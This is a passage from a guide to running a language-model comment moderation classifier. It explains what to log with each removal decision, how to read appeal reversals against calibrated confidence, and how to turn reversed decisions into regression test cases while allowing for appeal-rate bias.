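Huang's division also depends on recognising which cases are hard, and Yadav found that a model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that raters disagree about. An appeal can help because it shows that at least one person disagrees with the decision, and it often includes their reasons. But if reviewers uphold nearly every decision without reading the case, commenters get neither accurate decisions nor a real hearing.

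### What to log with each decision

To work out what went wrong, a reviewer needs to know what the classifier received and how the operator had set it up. The ICO recommends an audit trail of the key points behind an automated decision. Its guidance covers decisions with serious effects, which may include closing an account but rarely include removing one comment. An audit trail is still useful to a forum for these smaller decisions. The table shows a log entry for an invented removal.

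| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and time | Removed, 14 November 2026, 09:12 |
| Input | The comment and the one before it, exactly as sent to the model |
| Model | Full name and date of the snapshot |
| Prompt and policy | Prompt version 14, policy version 6 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, threshold 0.80 |
| Output | "Flag", flag probability 0.91 |
| Calibrated confidence | 0.74 |
| Route | Automatic, no human review |
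| Notice | Rule 3, slurs, with the words at issue |
| Appeal | Author's context, reviewer, outcome, reason and dates |

The operator should save the classifier's output at the time of each decision, because a later run may not reproduce it. If a hosted service has no dated versions, the operator can record the service name and the date of the last control-set test.

The log helps the operator tell ordinary errors from new faults. At a calibrated confidence of 0.74, about one verdict in four should be wrong, so one reversal is unsurprising. Several reversals at 0.99 suggest that the calibration has failed or that the classifier consistently misjudges some kind of comment. Suppose prompts 13 and 14 each removed 500 comments, and appeals reversed 10 of the removals under prompt 13 and 30 under prompt 14. The operator should suspect prompt 14 but audit a random sample of its removals to check,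 because commenters may just have appealed more often while it was in use.

Logs also contain personal data and abusive text that the forum has taken down. The operator should limit who can read them and set a deletion date, which has to fall after the appeal deadline and the end of any open dispute.

### Turning reversals into test cases

The reviewer should record why each decision changed, because the remedies differ. If the classifier misinterpreted the text it was given, the comment should be added to the regression tests for later prompts and models. If the comment's author supplied missing context, the test case should include that context, or the operator should have people review similar comments. If the rule was unclear, it should be rewritten. A reversal caused by a software bug or a policy change is not evidence that the model misinterpreted the comment.

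Reversed removals should be kept in a separate file from the random test set. They are all acceptable comments, so a classifier that flagged nothing would get every one of them right. The operator can therefore pair each one with a similar comment that should be removed, such as an attack that uses the same slur. Removals upheld on appeal are also useful for this because a person has reviewed them. When someone reports a comment and successfully appeals the decision to leave it up, that comment can be added as an example of a miss.

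Threadsafe corrects for how it selects its samples, but the operator can't do the same for appeals because nobody knows how likely each author was to appeal. Suppose the classifier wrongly removes 100 comments by regular members and 100 by newcomers. If 20% of the regulars appeal and 5% of the newcomers do, the file will contain 20 cases from regulars and 5 from newcomers. The classifier would seem to make four times as many mistakes about regulars as about newcomers, although it made 100 about each group.

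The operator should keep some of these cases out of prompt development, as with other test texts, then check that a new prompt classifies them correctly without raising the miss rate on the random test set.
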